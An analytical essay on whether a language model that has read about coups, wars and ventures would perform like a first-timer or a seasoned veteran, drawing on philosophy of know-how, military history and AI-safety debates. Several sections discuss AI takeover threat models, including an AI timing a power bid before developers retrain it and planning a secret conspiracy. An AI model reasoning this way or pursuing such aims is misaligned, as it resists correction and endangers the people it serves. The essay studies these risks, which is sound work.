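# Whether an AI trained on all recorded history meets new situations as a first-timer or as a veteran

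## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of human writing, including memoirs, court records, newspaper archives and works of history. A model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude can therefore recount hundreds of coups, including who commanded the armoured brigade, when the radio station fell and why the garrison outside the capital stayed in its barracks, but no model has ever taken part in one. If a model did attempt a coup, a military campaign or a large business venture, would it resemble a first-timer or a veteran?

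A model might resemble a first-timer, who has never attempted a given kind of undertaking, however much they have read about it. It might instead resemble a widely read veteran, who has both practised the undertaking and studied many precedents. Or it may resemble neither. The answer matters in practice. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, warns that exclusive access to advanced AI could supply such a group with political strategy, propaganda and a search for legal weak points in a constitution. How useful that help would be depends on what a model can do when it has read about coups but never taken part in one. The same question affects forecasts of an AI's own chances of success, because human success rates apply to a model only if the people they were drawn from resembled it.

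### Undertakings that allow one attempt

Much of the interest in the question comes from an argument about projects that nobody gets to repeat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to launching a space probe or fighting a war for national survival, because whoever fails badly enough cannot try again. He expects the reply that a large project contains many small attempts, and calls it a fallacy of composition. A shoe company can redesign its shoe many times, but at some point the funders run out of money or the key employees lose hope, and the founders have used their one attempt at the company.

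In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the funder Open Philanthropy, examines an older argument of Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky argued that people must get alignment, the task of giving AI systems safe aims, right on the "first critical try", because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. Humans make this try, and Carlsmith places it at the first moment when an AI, or a set of AIs, could disempower all humans by choosing to.

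Several of his observations make the phrase less alarming than it sounds. Any act that relies on an assumption is a critical try if being wrong would be fatal. Sipping from a bottle of water is one, because the water might be poisoned, but nobody worries because it almost certainly isn't. People also get complex technical things right the first time, as with the moon landing, generally by practicing beforehand in settings that resemble the real one but where failure does less harm. The worry must then be that no low-stakes setting resembles the real one closely enough. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in a comment under *Irretrievability*, accepts that there is a first critical try but expects experiments to teach a great deal before it arrives. Yudkowsky answers that NASA tested its probes too and still lost some. Another commenter under Yudkowsky's essay observed that the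 remaining disagreement is about how much carries over from testing to reality, which the essay's arguments cannot determine. That seems right, since rehearsal was enough for the moon landing but not for the lost probes.

The reasoning also applies to an AI making its own bid for power, since its developers would presumably shut down or retrain a system that tried and failed. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an AI whose aims its developers do not share. Waiting lets the AI become more capable, but its developers could also alter its aims through further training or abandon it for a newer model. The best time to act depends on how fast its chances of success improve compared with how fast its aims drift. That time may come early, while the AI is still worse than people at many things. One commenter doubted this, expecting any system with more than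 about a 5% chance of success to reason well about its timing. Another thought an AI would first look for less risky ways to get what it wants. If the post is right, the AI would act under-prepared because it would lose its chance if it took the time to prepare.

### "Zero samples"

However, people often succeed at things nobody has done before. This observation appears in an exchange under Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), an essay on how suddenly a far more capable kind of AI could arrive. Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, argues in the essay that a human brain needs no redesign for a new job. For example, a person controlling an unfamiliar remote-operated robot works out how to use it and improves within hours.

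Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that how an AI acquires a skill makes little difference. If AIs can quickly and cheaply build their own training for each new job, they can still do the job. Byrnes answered with the example of running a restaurant. He wrote that people who expect language models to reach that level imagine training them on the emails and files of successful restaurateurs, or building a simulated restaurant for them to practise in. He objected that no human owner has ever learned the trade that way, and that the method fails where the records do not exist. He added that talk of "sample efficiency", meaning how much a learner gets out of each example, can easily mislead people: "Humans often do things that have never been done before." He asked what efficiency could mean when there are "zero samples". Greenblatt agreed that the measure is meaningless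 where no learning takes place, but thought one could still compare what an AI and a person learn from the same data, for instance on the job. He also doubted that a generally capable AI would need the simulated restaurant.

Byrnes believes language models lack the ability he describes and expects some other design to have it, so his remark does not defend them. In June 2025, he gave the example that no existing AI could found a company unaided and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue. A commenter objected that very few humans can do that either, and that those few take years to do it.

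When applied to people, "zero samples" counts only examples of the whole task. *The Trap of the Three Buckets* (2026) describes a child who sees one dog and then recognises others. Before seeing that dog, the child had spent years learning about objects, faces, movement and sound. *The Tools Challenge* (Allen et al., 2019) describes campers who must drive in tent stakes without a hammer. They choose a rock over a water bottle because they already understand roughly how force and weight work, and if it fails they try a heavier rock or another grip. A verbal description can also replace some direct experience. In Meta's *What is zero-shot learning*, a person who has never seen a flamingo can pick one out after hearing that it is pink with long, sticklike legs, provided they have seen other birds. In each case the whole is new, but the person has long experience with its parts. A model has mostly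 descriptions of the parts, and much of the disagreement is about how well those descriptions prepare it for something new.

### Knowing, doing and hearing about it

Learning to drive illustrates the distinctions at issue. Someone who has studied the rules of the road and can explain what a clutch does has *descriptive knowledge*, which is knowledge of facts about how people do something. Someone who has driven for a year has *practised skill*, the ability to do something well, gained by doing it and being corrected by results such as a stalled engine or a scraped gatepost. *Vicarious experience* is what a person learns from other people's attempts, by watching from the passenger seat, hearing about a cousin's skid on black ice, or reading an accident report. An accident report adds to descriptive knowledge too, but unlike the rules of the road, it follows an attempt from decision to consequence.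 Philosophers disagree over whether practised skill is itself just more knowledge of facts.

Driving also shows how little practice a person can need to learn a new skill after years of other experience. A contributor to the discussion of *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* pointed out that a learner needs about thirty hours at the wheel, after some eighteen years of life. No general learning algorithm known at the time could spend an equivalent eighteen years in virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive a real car in thirty hours. A person's eighteen years include a good deal of reading and watching, but also walking, cycling and getting out of the way of cars.

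Reading and practice vary separately, and crossing them gives four positions. The table takes command in war as the undertaking.

| | Has not practised it | Has practised it |
|---|---|---|
| **Has not read about it** | A recruit in the first week of training | An illiterate veteran of many campaigns |
| **Has read about it** | A staff-college graduate who has never commanded in war | A seasoned general who is also a scholar of past campaigns |

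The recruit and the graduate are both first-timers, and the scholar-general is the widely read veteran. A model that has learned only from text belongs with the graduate, but the two differ greatly. A person who read eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would get through about 2.6 billion words in sixty years. A large model trains on trillions of words, and each trillion would take about 380 such lifetimes to read. The graduate, however, has done far more than read. Staff colleges teach mid-career officers, who have already led soldiers, given orders that somebody misunderstood and watched exercises go wrong. Even a military historian who never served has haggled, quarrelled and misjudged people.

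The model has read nearly everything and practised none of it. No human being has been in that position, because nobody can read without also living. Findings about graduates may therefore mislead in either direction when applied to a model, which has read far more than they have but lacks the ordinary practice they draw on to understand what they read.

### What "new" can mean

A situation may be new only to the actor. A lieutenant who crosses a river under fire for the first time is doing something armies have done for millennia and described at length. Reading should help most in such cases, and a model has read more than any officer.

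A situation may instead be new to the written record. NASA launched Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, in September 1992 and lost contact with it eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. According to Yudkowsky, the most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked through a valve, gathered in the feed lines during the long weightless flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers had earlier probes to learn from, test chambers on the ground and all the relevant physics, but no earlier mission had put that hardware through that journey. Yudkowsky still credits what they knew with getting the probe nearly to Mars.

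The record may also be ample but out of date because the opponent has changed. In 1929 France began to build the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts designed around the lessons of the First World War. Its planners expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forest, which would leave time to bring up troops. But the Germans had prepared carefully for that terrain, and in May 1940 they kept French bombers away with their own aircraft and came through too fast for the French to respond. Yudkowsky thinks France's experience of fighting the same enemy a generation earlier was part of the trouble, because it left French generals confident of things that were no longer true. The generals had also ignored war games that pointed to the Ardennes, so they failed partly because they didn't use evidence already on record.

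An AI that tried to seize power would face all these kinds of novelty. It would never have done so before, and no history describes an AI doing it. The defenders would have the same histories and could prepare for an adversary that had learned from them.

### How a model learns

The first stage of a model's training is *pretraining*. The developers cut text into short pieces called tokens, and for each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make the actual next token more likely. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of one in four gives a penalty of about 1.39, and one in two gives about 0.69. Over trillions of tokens the model learns whatever lowers the penalty, including what tends to happen after a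 colonel takes over the television station. Only the text corrects the model. If it wrongly predicts how a coup ended, training moves it closer to the written account, but it never tries another move to find out what the garrison would have done. Pretraining therefore supplies descriptive knowledge and something like vicarious experience. Tom Reed points out in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that programming is an exception, because there the written record is the work itself.

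In *reinforcement learning*, which normally follows, the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. Suppose it writes sixteen versions of a program and four pass the tests. The procedure then shifts the weights towards the kind of output that passed and away from the kind that failed. This is practice in the ordinary sense, because the model is corrected by the results of its own acts. Earlier reading can make such practice more productive. Quanta Magazine's *Machines Learn Better if We Teach Them the Basics* (2023) describes software agents that learned faster, and acquired skills they would otherwise have missed, because they took in basic concepts before they began to act. But somebody has to provide the tasks and the scoring. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments, as saying that one engineer spends a week on one environment to repair one failure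 in a leading model. A computer can test a program in seconds, but it cannot run a real coup ten thousand times and grade the outcomes.

The last kind of learning happens *within a single task* and doesn't change the model's weights. During a long task, the model keeps a running text of its actions and their results, such as error messages, a supplier's replies or last week's sales. Each further step depends on that text, so a failed step can change the next one. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model loses what it learned when the task ends, unless someone saves the text or trains the model on it. When an undertaking allows only one attempt, this is usually the only way the model can still learn from results once the attempt has begun. The room for correction varies enormously. A business that runs for years allows thousands of adjustments, while a coup may last only one night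 and allow few.

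## The case that the model is a first-timer

In the simplest version of the first-timer view, a model that has read about five hundred coups is no better at carrying one out than a model that has read about five. The view rests on the idea that no amount of factual knowledge produces ability. Philosophers have argued over that idea since the 1940s, and several writers on AI have reached similar conclusions by looking at how machines learn.

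### Ryle's regress

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the classic case in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he attacked the "intellectualist legend", the idea that knowing how to do something is just knowing facts about it. Ryle thought it obvious that no set of truths would make a stupid player of a game clever as soon as he heard them. The Philosophers' Magazine illustrates his view with cooking. People can learn to cook from recipes, but a recipe describes what people who can already cook do, and those cooks weren't necessarily following one in their heads.

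Ryle also argued that the legend leads to an infinite regress, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out. Suppose that knowing how to do something is knowing some fact, and that using a fact requires considering it first. Considering a fact is itself something people do well or badly. A general may recall the wrong precedent, or recall the right one an hour too late. To consider the fact well, the general must know how to consider it, which on this theory requires considering a second fact first. Considering the second fact well requires a third, and so on, so nobody could ever begin to act. Since people do act, Ryle concluded that knowing how is not a store of known facts.

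A model faces a similar difficulty when it has to choose among precedents. Suppose it must decide how to approach a wavering garrison commander. It has read of commanders who gave in to threats, and of others who changed sides because somebody threatened them. A written rule for choosing between these cases would help only if the model could already tell when the rule applied. Ryle made a related point about a pupil who accepts the premises of an argument but cannot see that the conclusion follows. If the teacher adds another premise, that if the first premises are true then so is the conclusion, the pupil accepts that too and still doesn't see it. Adding more premises won't help, because the pupil lacks the ability to draw the inference.

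The regress depends on the doubtful assumption that people must consider a fact before they can use it. The philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out that a person leaving a room turns the doorknob, and so uses the knowledge that turning it opens the door, without thinking about it. The assumption is even less plausible for a language model. Training changes the model's weights, so the text it was trained on can affect its output without the model first retrieving a passage. The regress therefore doesn't show that training on text leaves a model without skill.

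### Stanley and Williamson's reply

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, defended the theory that Ryle had attacked. They limited the regress to intentional acts. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses know-how, but a clumsy person who trips does not. A driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red, but doesn't have to decide to think about it. If considering a fact need not be an intentional act, it needs no know-how of its own, and the regress stops. Alva Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, objected that the driver's thought might be intentional but unconscious. Stanley later argued that the regress would be just as much a problem for Ryle's own view, because if using a fact takes know-how, using know-how should take it too.

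Stanley and Williamson hold that a person knows how to do something if she knows, of some way of doing it, that she could do it that way. Knowing one working recipe is enough for knowing how to make pasta. But a swimming instructor can point to a swimmer and truly tell a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too," and the pupil can believe it and still drown. Stanley and Williamson therefore add that the person must know the way "under a practical mode of presentation", which means roughly that she must grasp it as someone who does it, not just as someone who watches it. Critics complain that this phrase relies on the know-how it is supposed to explain. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify it by comparison with a computer program. On her account, a practical grasp of a task breaks it down into steps that the person or system can already perform.

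Ryle would presumably say that a model that has only read about coups knows a great deal about them but does not know how to carry one out. However, he also thought people acquire know-how gradually, through training: "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated." Pretraining is also gradual, since it corrects the model's predictions trillions of times. The model practises continuing texts, so by Ryle's standards it could be skilled at writing orders and speeches without ever having commanded anyone. Carrying out a coup involves some writing of orders and speeches, so even on his view the model might not be a complete beginner.

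On Stanley and Williamson's theory, a model could in principle gain know-how by reading, but only if it learned a way that it could do the thing itself. Histories describe how colonels seized power with a uniform, a brigade and old friends in the capital. A model could learn from them how a colonel might seize power without learning how it might do so itself. On Pavese's account, it would also need to be able to perform every step. It could easily draft a decree, but it might not be able to win over a hostile officer. Even a model that knew how to do something might be unable to do it, because Stanley and Williamson accept that a ski instructor can know how to do a stunt that she is unable to do. Predicting how well a model would perform requires evidence about what models can do, which neither theory provides.

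### Rules and the five stages of skill

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer and mathematician, gave a more detailed account of how adults develop skill, dividing the process into five stages.

| Stage | What guides the learner | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Rules that take no account of circumstances | Changes gear at a set speed, even on a hill |
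| Advanced beginner | Rules, plus signs that the learner recognises from experience | Changes gear when the engine sounds strained |
| Competent | A plan that the learner chooses and feels responsible for | Picks the fastest route for an urgent trip |
| Proficient | An immediate sense of the situation, then a deliberate decision | Feels that the car is too fast for a wet bend, then decides whether to brake |
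| Expert | An immediate sense of both the situation and what to do | Eases off the accelerator without deciding to |

Rules belong to the first stage because a novice driver can't yet recognise a strained engine or a dangerous bend. So the rules have to refer to something anyone can identify, such as the number on the speedometer. With experience, the driver learns to respond to whole situations and needs the rules less.

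The brothers supported this with a chess experiment. Julio Kaplan, an international master, played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second, and he still more than held his own. The arithmetic presumably kept him from consciously working through rules, which suggests that an expert can find good moves without deliberating. But the experiment tested only one player at very fast chess, so it doesn't show that deliberation is useless to experts, especially in an unfamiliar position.

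If the Dreyfuses are right, a manual on coups can't take its reader beyond the first stage. But the AI they criticised consisted largely of "expert systems", programs built from rules that engineers wrote down after interviewing specialists. A language model instead learns from an enormous number of examples, which is closer to how the Dreyfuses thought experts learn. The main difference is that the model's examples are descriptions. The model has read that an engine sounded strained but may never have heard one, and it lacks any tacit knowledge that the driver didn't put into words. It has also never had to live with the results of a plan it chose, as the competent learner does. The five stages give us good reason to doubt that rules alone can produce an expert, but we can't infer from them how far a learner could get from millions of described cases.

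### The limits of human data

David Silver and Richard Sutton make a related argument without relying on philosophy. Silver was one of the main researchers behind the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that training on human data is reaching its limits and that future systems will learn mostly from their own experience. They accept that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but think it probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important areas. They imagine an AI trained on the human reasoning of 5,000 years ago, which might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago, which might use Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these ways of thinking by testing ideas against the world, which the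 AI could not do by imitation.

According to *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has since acted on the argument by leaving Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first funding round.

Silver and Sutton argue that there is an upper limit to what imitation can achieve, but that limit is well above a first-timer's level. Someone who could run a business as competently as an ordinary experienced owner would not be a beginner. Their view even implies that a model could learn much of a skill from records that capture it well. Their argument counts more heavily against the model when success requires something no person has worked out. Most coups reuse old methods, so a model helping officers stage one might seldom need to go beyond the record. An AI seizing power for itself would need to do so much more often, because that has never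 been done before.

### Slow learning and constant novelty

Other sceptics concentrate on how much practice AI needs. Their favourite example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*. By their count, it played the equivalent of 60,000 years of games against itself to reach the top league. Even a person who played sixteen hours a day from birth and reached that level only at thirty-five would have needed about 23 years of play, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much. Some top players also suspected that people who met AlphaStar repeatedly learned how to beat it, while its weights stayed fixed. The sceptics conclude that AlphaStar would probably win a match of five games but lose a match of a hundred. They argue that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data, because real situations keep changing.

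AlphaStar is evidence against the view that records give no skill. It could not learn the game from self-play alone, so DeepMind first trained it to copy a large collection of human games. Vinyals and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, reported that the version that had only copied people, before any practice of its own, was already better than 84% of human players. But a recording of a *StarCraft* game contains every command the player gave, while a history of a coup contains very little of what the plotters did. The point about long matches doesn't transfer easily either, because a coup resembles the short match, in which the defenders have little time to learn how their opponent behaves.

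Critics of the sceptics reply that AI can take over human work without learning as efficiently as people do, just as, one of them remarked, a plane doesn't need to flap its wings. AI is faster and cheaper than a human worker, so it can try far more approaches and read every paper on a subject.

The two sides argued in October 2025 about driverless cars. The sceptics said that the cars were few, kept to selected areas and relied on remote human staff, as one would expect of a system that copes badly with novelty. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, does sell rides with nobody at the wheel in several US cities, and by its own analysis its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights in December 2025, a number of its cars stalled in the streets. A slow learner can therefore become very good at a job through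 repetition and still mishandle an unusual situation, and a first coup offers no repetition and consists mostly of unusual situations.

The sceptics also asked, late in 2025, why no language model had yet produced a correct new idea in any field. That objection is out of date, because AI systems have since proved major open results in mathematics. These results show that AI can go beyond what people have written. But models can practise mathematics, since a computer can check their proofs, so the results don't show that AI can do this by reading alone.

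### Abilities that nobody has debugged

Another argument is that developers find and fix the faults that affect a system's intended work, and leave others because nobody notices them. Bobby Fischer became world chess champion and also believed wild conspiracy theories, which did no harm to his chess. Similarly, an AI that runs a paperclip factory could be excellent at its job but badly wrong about how governments respond to threats, because nobody would have debugged its understanding of geopolitics.

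Proponents of this argument expect many AIs to be able to start a takeover long before any can finish one. They say a takeover plan would contain steps that, like a backflip, nobody gets right on the first try, however many manuals they have read. There is also no training data for running a secret worldwide conspiracy.

Of the examples, the backflip comes closest to showing that reading gives no skill, but it depends on balance and timing, which words convey badly. Much of a conspiracy is planning, persuasion and keeping track of who knows what. Reading might help more with these, though it is unlikely to remove the need for practice.

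Some critics doubt that the relevant abilities would go untested. They argue that companies want AIs that can plan strategy, persuade people, secure computer networks and run large organisations, and that someone who can run a multinational corporation already has many of the skills needed to take over a country. This is a good reply for the parts of a takeover that resemble business, but a weaker one for skills that no company would deliberately train, such as judging whether a general will change sides.

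Others reply that a capable AI would know its own weaknesses. It would avoid plans that require a skill it has never practised, such as a backflip, or arrange for someone to train it. The sceptics answer that a long plan involving many people can't avoid every such step. The AI would also need to know which of its abilities are unreliable, which is hard to find out about an ability it has never used.

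### Know-how hidden in facts

*Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Ryle's distinction to future AI. Its author argues that knowing how is what matters when people talk about intelligence, and that people produced most theoretical knowledge by trying things and writing down what happened. An AI attempting something radically new would have no such knowledge to draw on, so it would have to make its own mistakes. The author fears that a superintelligent AI might accidentally kill people while attempting some advanced physics, and expects that it would soon be able to wipe out humanity deliberately.

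A commenter asked whether factual knowledge at least reduces the number of failures a learner needs, since otherwise schools and books would be worthless. The author agreed, so the two differ only over how large the reduction can be. The commenter thinks it could be very large, because recorded facts contain much know-how that nobody has extracted. What people have written down might already be enough to work out how to do some things no human has ever done, without further experiments. The commenter also suggests that an AI might need to solve only the kind of problem that a person could solve with a thousand years of thought and a hundred simultaneous first attempts, only one of which had to work.

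The commenter's idea is most convincing where stable laws govern the outcome. Engineers can calculate whether a new bridge design will stand, because the strength of steel doesn't depend on what anyone expects. A coup often depends on what each officer believes the others will do that night, and a plotter can't work that out from past coups alone. Making a hundred attempts at once against the same government would also be hard, because the first to fail would alert it to the rest.

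## The case that the model is a widely read veteran

The opposing view starts from how little any one person experiences. A general may command in only a handful of major battles, and few officers take part in more than one or two coups. A model has absorbed accounts of what thousands of such people tried and how it turned out. If those accounts are stored experience, the model starts with far more of it than anyone could gather in a lifetime, much as a doctor who inherits a century of case notes starts ahead of one who has only her own patients to learn from. The comparison overstates the model's advantage, because the doctor has also treated patients. People made the same general argument about history books long before anyone applied it to computers.

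### History as training for action

The Greek historian Polybius opened his *Histories*, written in the second century BCE, by saying that practically every earlier historian had called studying the past the best education for a political career and the only way to learn to bear bad luck with dignity. In another passage, which appears in *Polybius on the value of learning history*, he argues that people can improve through their own misfortunes or through other people's. Their own teach the lesson more clearly but hurt more, so nobody should choose to suffer a disaster when they could learn from someone else's.

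Polybius therefore recommends vicarious experience because it is easier and safer than firsthand experience, but he admits that it teaches less clearly. He also had practical experience, having been a politician in the Achaean League, a federation of Greek cities, until the Romans deported him and about a thousand other prominent Achaeans after winning the Battle of Pydna in 168 BCE. He was advising people preparing for political careers, in which they would gain experience of their own, whereas a model would have only what it had read.

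Niccolò Machiavelli, a Florentine official and diplomat, similarly advised rulers in *The Prince* to read about great commanders, work out why they won or lost, and imitate the best of them. But he also wanted rulers to go hunting, so that they would get used to hardship and learn how hills, valleys, rivers and marshes lie. He praised Philopoemen, an Achaean general who would stop on country outings to ask his friends what they should do if an enemy appeared on a nearby hill. A language model can answer such questions, but it may have learned about terrain only from descriptions.

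The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who had fought against Napoleon, was more careful about what reading can do. In *On War*, he argued that nobody can write a set of rules that will carry a commander through a war, because the enemy reacts, information is poor, and much depends on fear and courage. Theory can describe only kinds of situation, and a commander always faces a particular one. He still thought study worthwhile, because it spares each generation from having to work everything out again. It should educate the mind of the future commander, "but not accompany him to the field of battle", just as a tutor forms a young man's mind without leading him by the hand throughout his life.

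Clausewitz thought that thorough study of military history could gradually turn into skill, but only if the commander made the knowledge entirely his own. An architect can work out how strong a pier must be by applying someone else's formula almost mechanically, while a commander has to decide at any moment as conditions keep changing. A model looks better placed to do this than an officer who relies on books, because training builds what it has read into its weights. But Clausewitz also wanted the commander to know the characters of the leading people and the habits and faults of his own troops, knowledge he thought came from observing people and from experience of life, as well as from study. No history describes the colonel who commands the second battalion today, so a model would have to rely on what other people reported about him or on what it could learn by questioning him. A veteran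 could do both and also draw on a lifetime of experience with other officers.

Clausewitz also observed that the greatest generals had rarely come from the most learned officers, and that some men had succeeded in high command after doing something different. This is awkward for both views of the model, because it suggests that a model's enormous reading may add little and that long practice may not be essential either. He thought this was because a commander needs to know only a few things, which are simple but hard to apply. However, he gave no count of learned and unlearned generals, and even the most learned officer of his day had read only a tiny fraction of what a model has.

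### Learning from one case or none

A learner can also try to get more out of each case. Organisations that work hard to avoid disasters have to do this, because they have few disasters to study. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, described two ways organisations can learn when they have very little experience of something. An organisation can experience a rare event more fully, by describing it closely and interpreting it in several ways. It can also simulate experience, by studying events that nearly happened and imagining others that could have.

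The Flight Safety Foundation's *The Need for Learning From All Operations* (2022) applies these ideas to aviation. It recommends treating an accident as a detailed story rather than a single data point. People with different expertise will interpret the same accident differently, and an airline can learn by combining their interpretations. An accident also consists of many small events, such as a pilot mishearing an instruction or a mechanic being called away halfway through a job, and these may be much more common than the accident itself.

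A coup can be broken down in the same way, into events such as a late lorry, an officer losing his nerve and a minister escaping through a side door. The model has often read several accounts of the same coup, written by people on both sides and by later journalists and historians. It has also read about many late lorries and frightened subordinates in other settings. So it has read about most of the things that happen in a coup, even if it has read about few coups of exactly the kind it faces.

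However, many interpretations of one event still count as one case. *Experiencing the Improbable*, a later paper on rare events, distinguishes between treating such an event as evidence about a probability and trying to make sense of it. Thirty books about one coup may greatly improve a reader's understanding of how it unfolded, but they add only one coup to any calculation of how often coups succeed.

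Near misses supply more cases. Michal Tamuz, who co-wrote the 1991 paper, later described how American aviation collects them. Pilots and air traffic controllers send confidential reports of dangerous incidents to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA manages. Pilots who report a possible breach of the rules get some protection from punishment. According to Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, analysts learned from reading the reports that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even when they followed at the prescribed distance. But the findings didn't reach the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, which took corrective action only after several accidents.

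This success is weaker evidence for the model than it first appears, because the analysts were already veterans. They were retired pilots and controllers, and their years of flying or directing aircraft presumably helped them tell which reports described a routine fright and which described something new. The example therefore shows what written reports can teach people who already know the work, but not how much they would teach someone who doesn't.

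Even experienced people can draw the wrong lesson from a near miss, since it shows both that a disaster almost happened and that it didn't. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* describes an experiment in which students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a narrow escape as after a success. The paper also proposes that people who know about near misses take more risks because they feel less in danger. A model that learns from what people write could also learn to mistake luck for good judgement.

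The remaining method is to imagine alternatives. Flight Safety Foundation suggests treating each event as one draw from a distribution of events that could have happened. Someone studying a successful coup might ask what would have followed if a bridge had been closed or a general had answered his telephone, and can imagine dozens of coups this way. But the learner's existing beliefs determine how the imagined coups end. An officer who wrongly believes that provincial garrisons always follow the capital will imagine them doing so every time. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* reports that people who face rare events tend to fall back on earlier beliefs and wishful thinking. March and colleagues warned that the methods they observed guarantee neither valid knowledge nor better performance.

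A reader can also go wrong by studying only the dramatic cases. The Foundation gives the example of two sectors of airspace. In sector Blue, 70% of incidents happen while aircraft are climbing or descending, compared with 50% in sector Red. But aircraft in Blue spend 70% of their flying time climbing or descending, and those in Red only 10%. In Blue, then, an hour of climbing or descending produces no more incidents than an hour of level flight, while in Red it produces nine times as many. Most workshop audiences wrongly conclude from the incident percentages that Blue has the bigger problem with climbs and descents.

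Nobody could work that out from the incident reports alone. Similarly, a specialist who reads only about coups learns what plotters did, but not how often other officers did the same things without a coup following. A model has an advantage over that specialist because it has also read a great deal about ordinary military and political life, although people record ordinary days much less thoroughly than dramatic ones.

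### Pizarro at Cajamarca

One of the best-known examples of what stored experience might be worth comes from the Spanish conquest of Peru. On 16 November 1532, 168 Spaniards under Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca leader Atahuallpa in the highland city of Cajamarca. In *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, the anthropologist R. Alan Covey describes the seizure as the violent betrayal of negotiations that were still going on, though popular accounts often call it a battle.

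Pizarro and Atahuallpa had exchanged messages while the Spaniards travelled into the mountains. When Pizarro reached Cajamarca, he sent his cavalry to Atahuallpa's camp a few miles away, with gifts and an offer to fight against Atahuallpa's enemies. Atahuallpa agreed to meet him the next day and offered the riders maize beer, which to the Incas meant that the Spaniards were now his subjects. Meanwhile the other Spaniards were placing guns on a ceremonial platform in the city's main square and hiding horsemen in the buildings around it. They waited through the night and all the next day, and a witness recalled that some men wet themselves in terror.

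Atahuallpa arrived late in the afternoon on a litter, with unarmed attendants who sang and cleared stones and grass from his path. Some of his followers carried slings, but the experienced soldiers at the core of his army were not with him. He found the square empty and sent people into the buildings, where they discovered the Spaniards. He ordered the Spaniards to come out and demanded payment for what they had stolen and the people they had killed on their way. A friar, Vicente de Valverde, came forward with a religious book and spoke about Christianity through interpreters. When Atahuallpa rejected the book, Pizarro gave the signal. The guns fired, the horsemen charged, and the Spaniards hacked at the men carrying the litter until it fell and Pizarro could seize Atahuallpa. They then massacred those who could not escape the square.

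Atahuallpa filled a large room with gold and two more with silver in exchange for a promise of freedom. The Spaniards then accused him of plotting against them, held a hasty trial with little evidence and executed him. Covey stresses that on the afternoon they captured Atahuallpa, the Spaniards thought they had taken a valuable hostage, not conquered an empire. After killing him, Pizarro chose an Inca prince to rule in his place.

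### What the Spaniards had read or heard

In *Why did Atahuallpa walk into the trap?*, an excerpt from *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, Jared Diamond (1997) gives literacy as a large part of the answer. Atahuallpa knew about the Spaniards only by word of mouth, mainly from an envoy who had spent two days with them when they were badly disorganised. The envoy told him that they were not fighters and that he could tie them all up if given 200 men. The Spaniards began conquering Panama, about 600 miles from the Inca frontier, in 1510, but the Incas apparently heard nothing of them until Pizarro landed on their coast in 1527.

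Pizarro knew little about the Incas either, apart from what he had learned by questioning people he met on the coast. But he came from a society whose books described distant civilisations and several thousand years of European history. Diamond adds that Pizarro deliberately copied the strategy of Hernán Cortés, who had taken the Aztec ruler Moctezuma hostage in Mexico. In the book, he concludes that literacy made the Spaniards "heirs to a huge body of knowledge" about human behaviour and history. If he is right, a model should benefit even more, since it has read far more of that knowledge than any Spaniard had.

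Critics answer that Pizarro could not read. Cortés had completed his conquest only about eleven years earlier, and Spaniards everywhere in the Americas must have talked about it, so Pizarro would have known roughly what Cortés did even if Spain had had no writing. The critics seem right that the ambush itself is poor evidence for the power of books, though books might still have influenced Pizarro through companions who had read them. Atahuallpa's ignorance is poor evidence too, because a single traveller from Panama could have warned him as well as a book could.

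Covey's account partly rescues Diamond's argument, because it shows other ways an illiterate man could have learned from the experience of strangers. Knights in medieval Spain and Portugal regularly captured nobles in battle and held them for ransom. Pizarro's men knew of this practice from ballads about heroes such as El Cid. They also had recent examples. Spanish forces had captured King Francis I of France at Pavia in 1525, and Pope Clement VII had surrendered to the Habsburg emperor's soldiers when they sacked Rome in 1527. Both captives won their freedom through large payments and political concessions. So other people's experience probably did help the Spaniards, but much of it came from songs and news.

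The precedents were less encouraging than they may have sounded. Francis repudiated his concessions soon after his release. In Mexico, holding Moctezuma gave Cortés several months of control, but then the Aztecs rose, Moctezuma died and the Spaniards fled the capital with heavy losses. A model would have read how each of these stories ended, which is an advantage over someone who has only heard a ballad, but it would still have to choose the right precedent.

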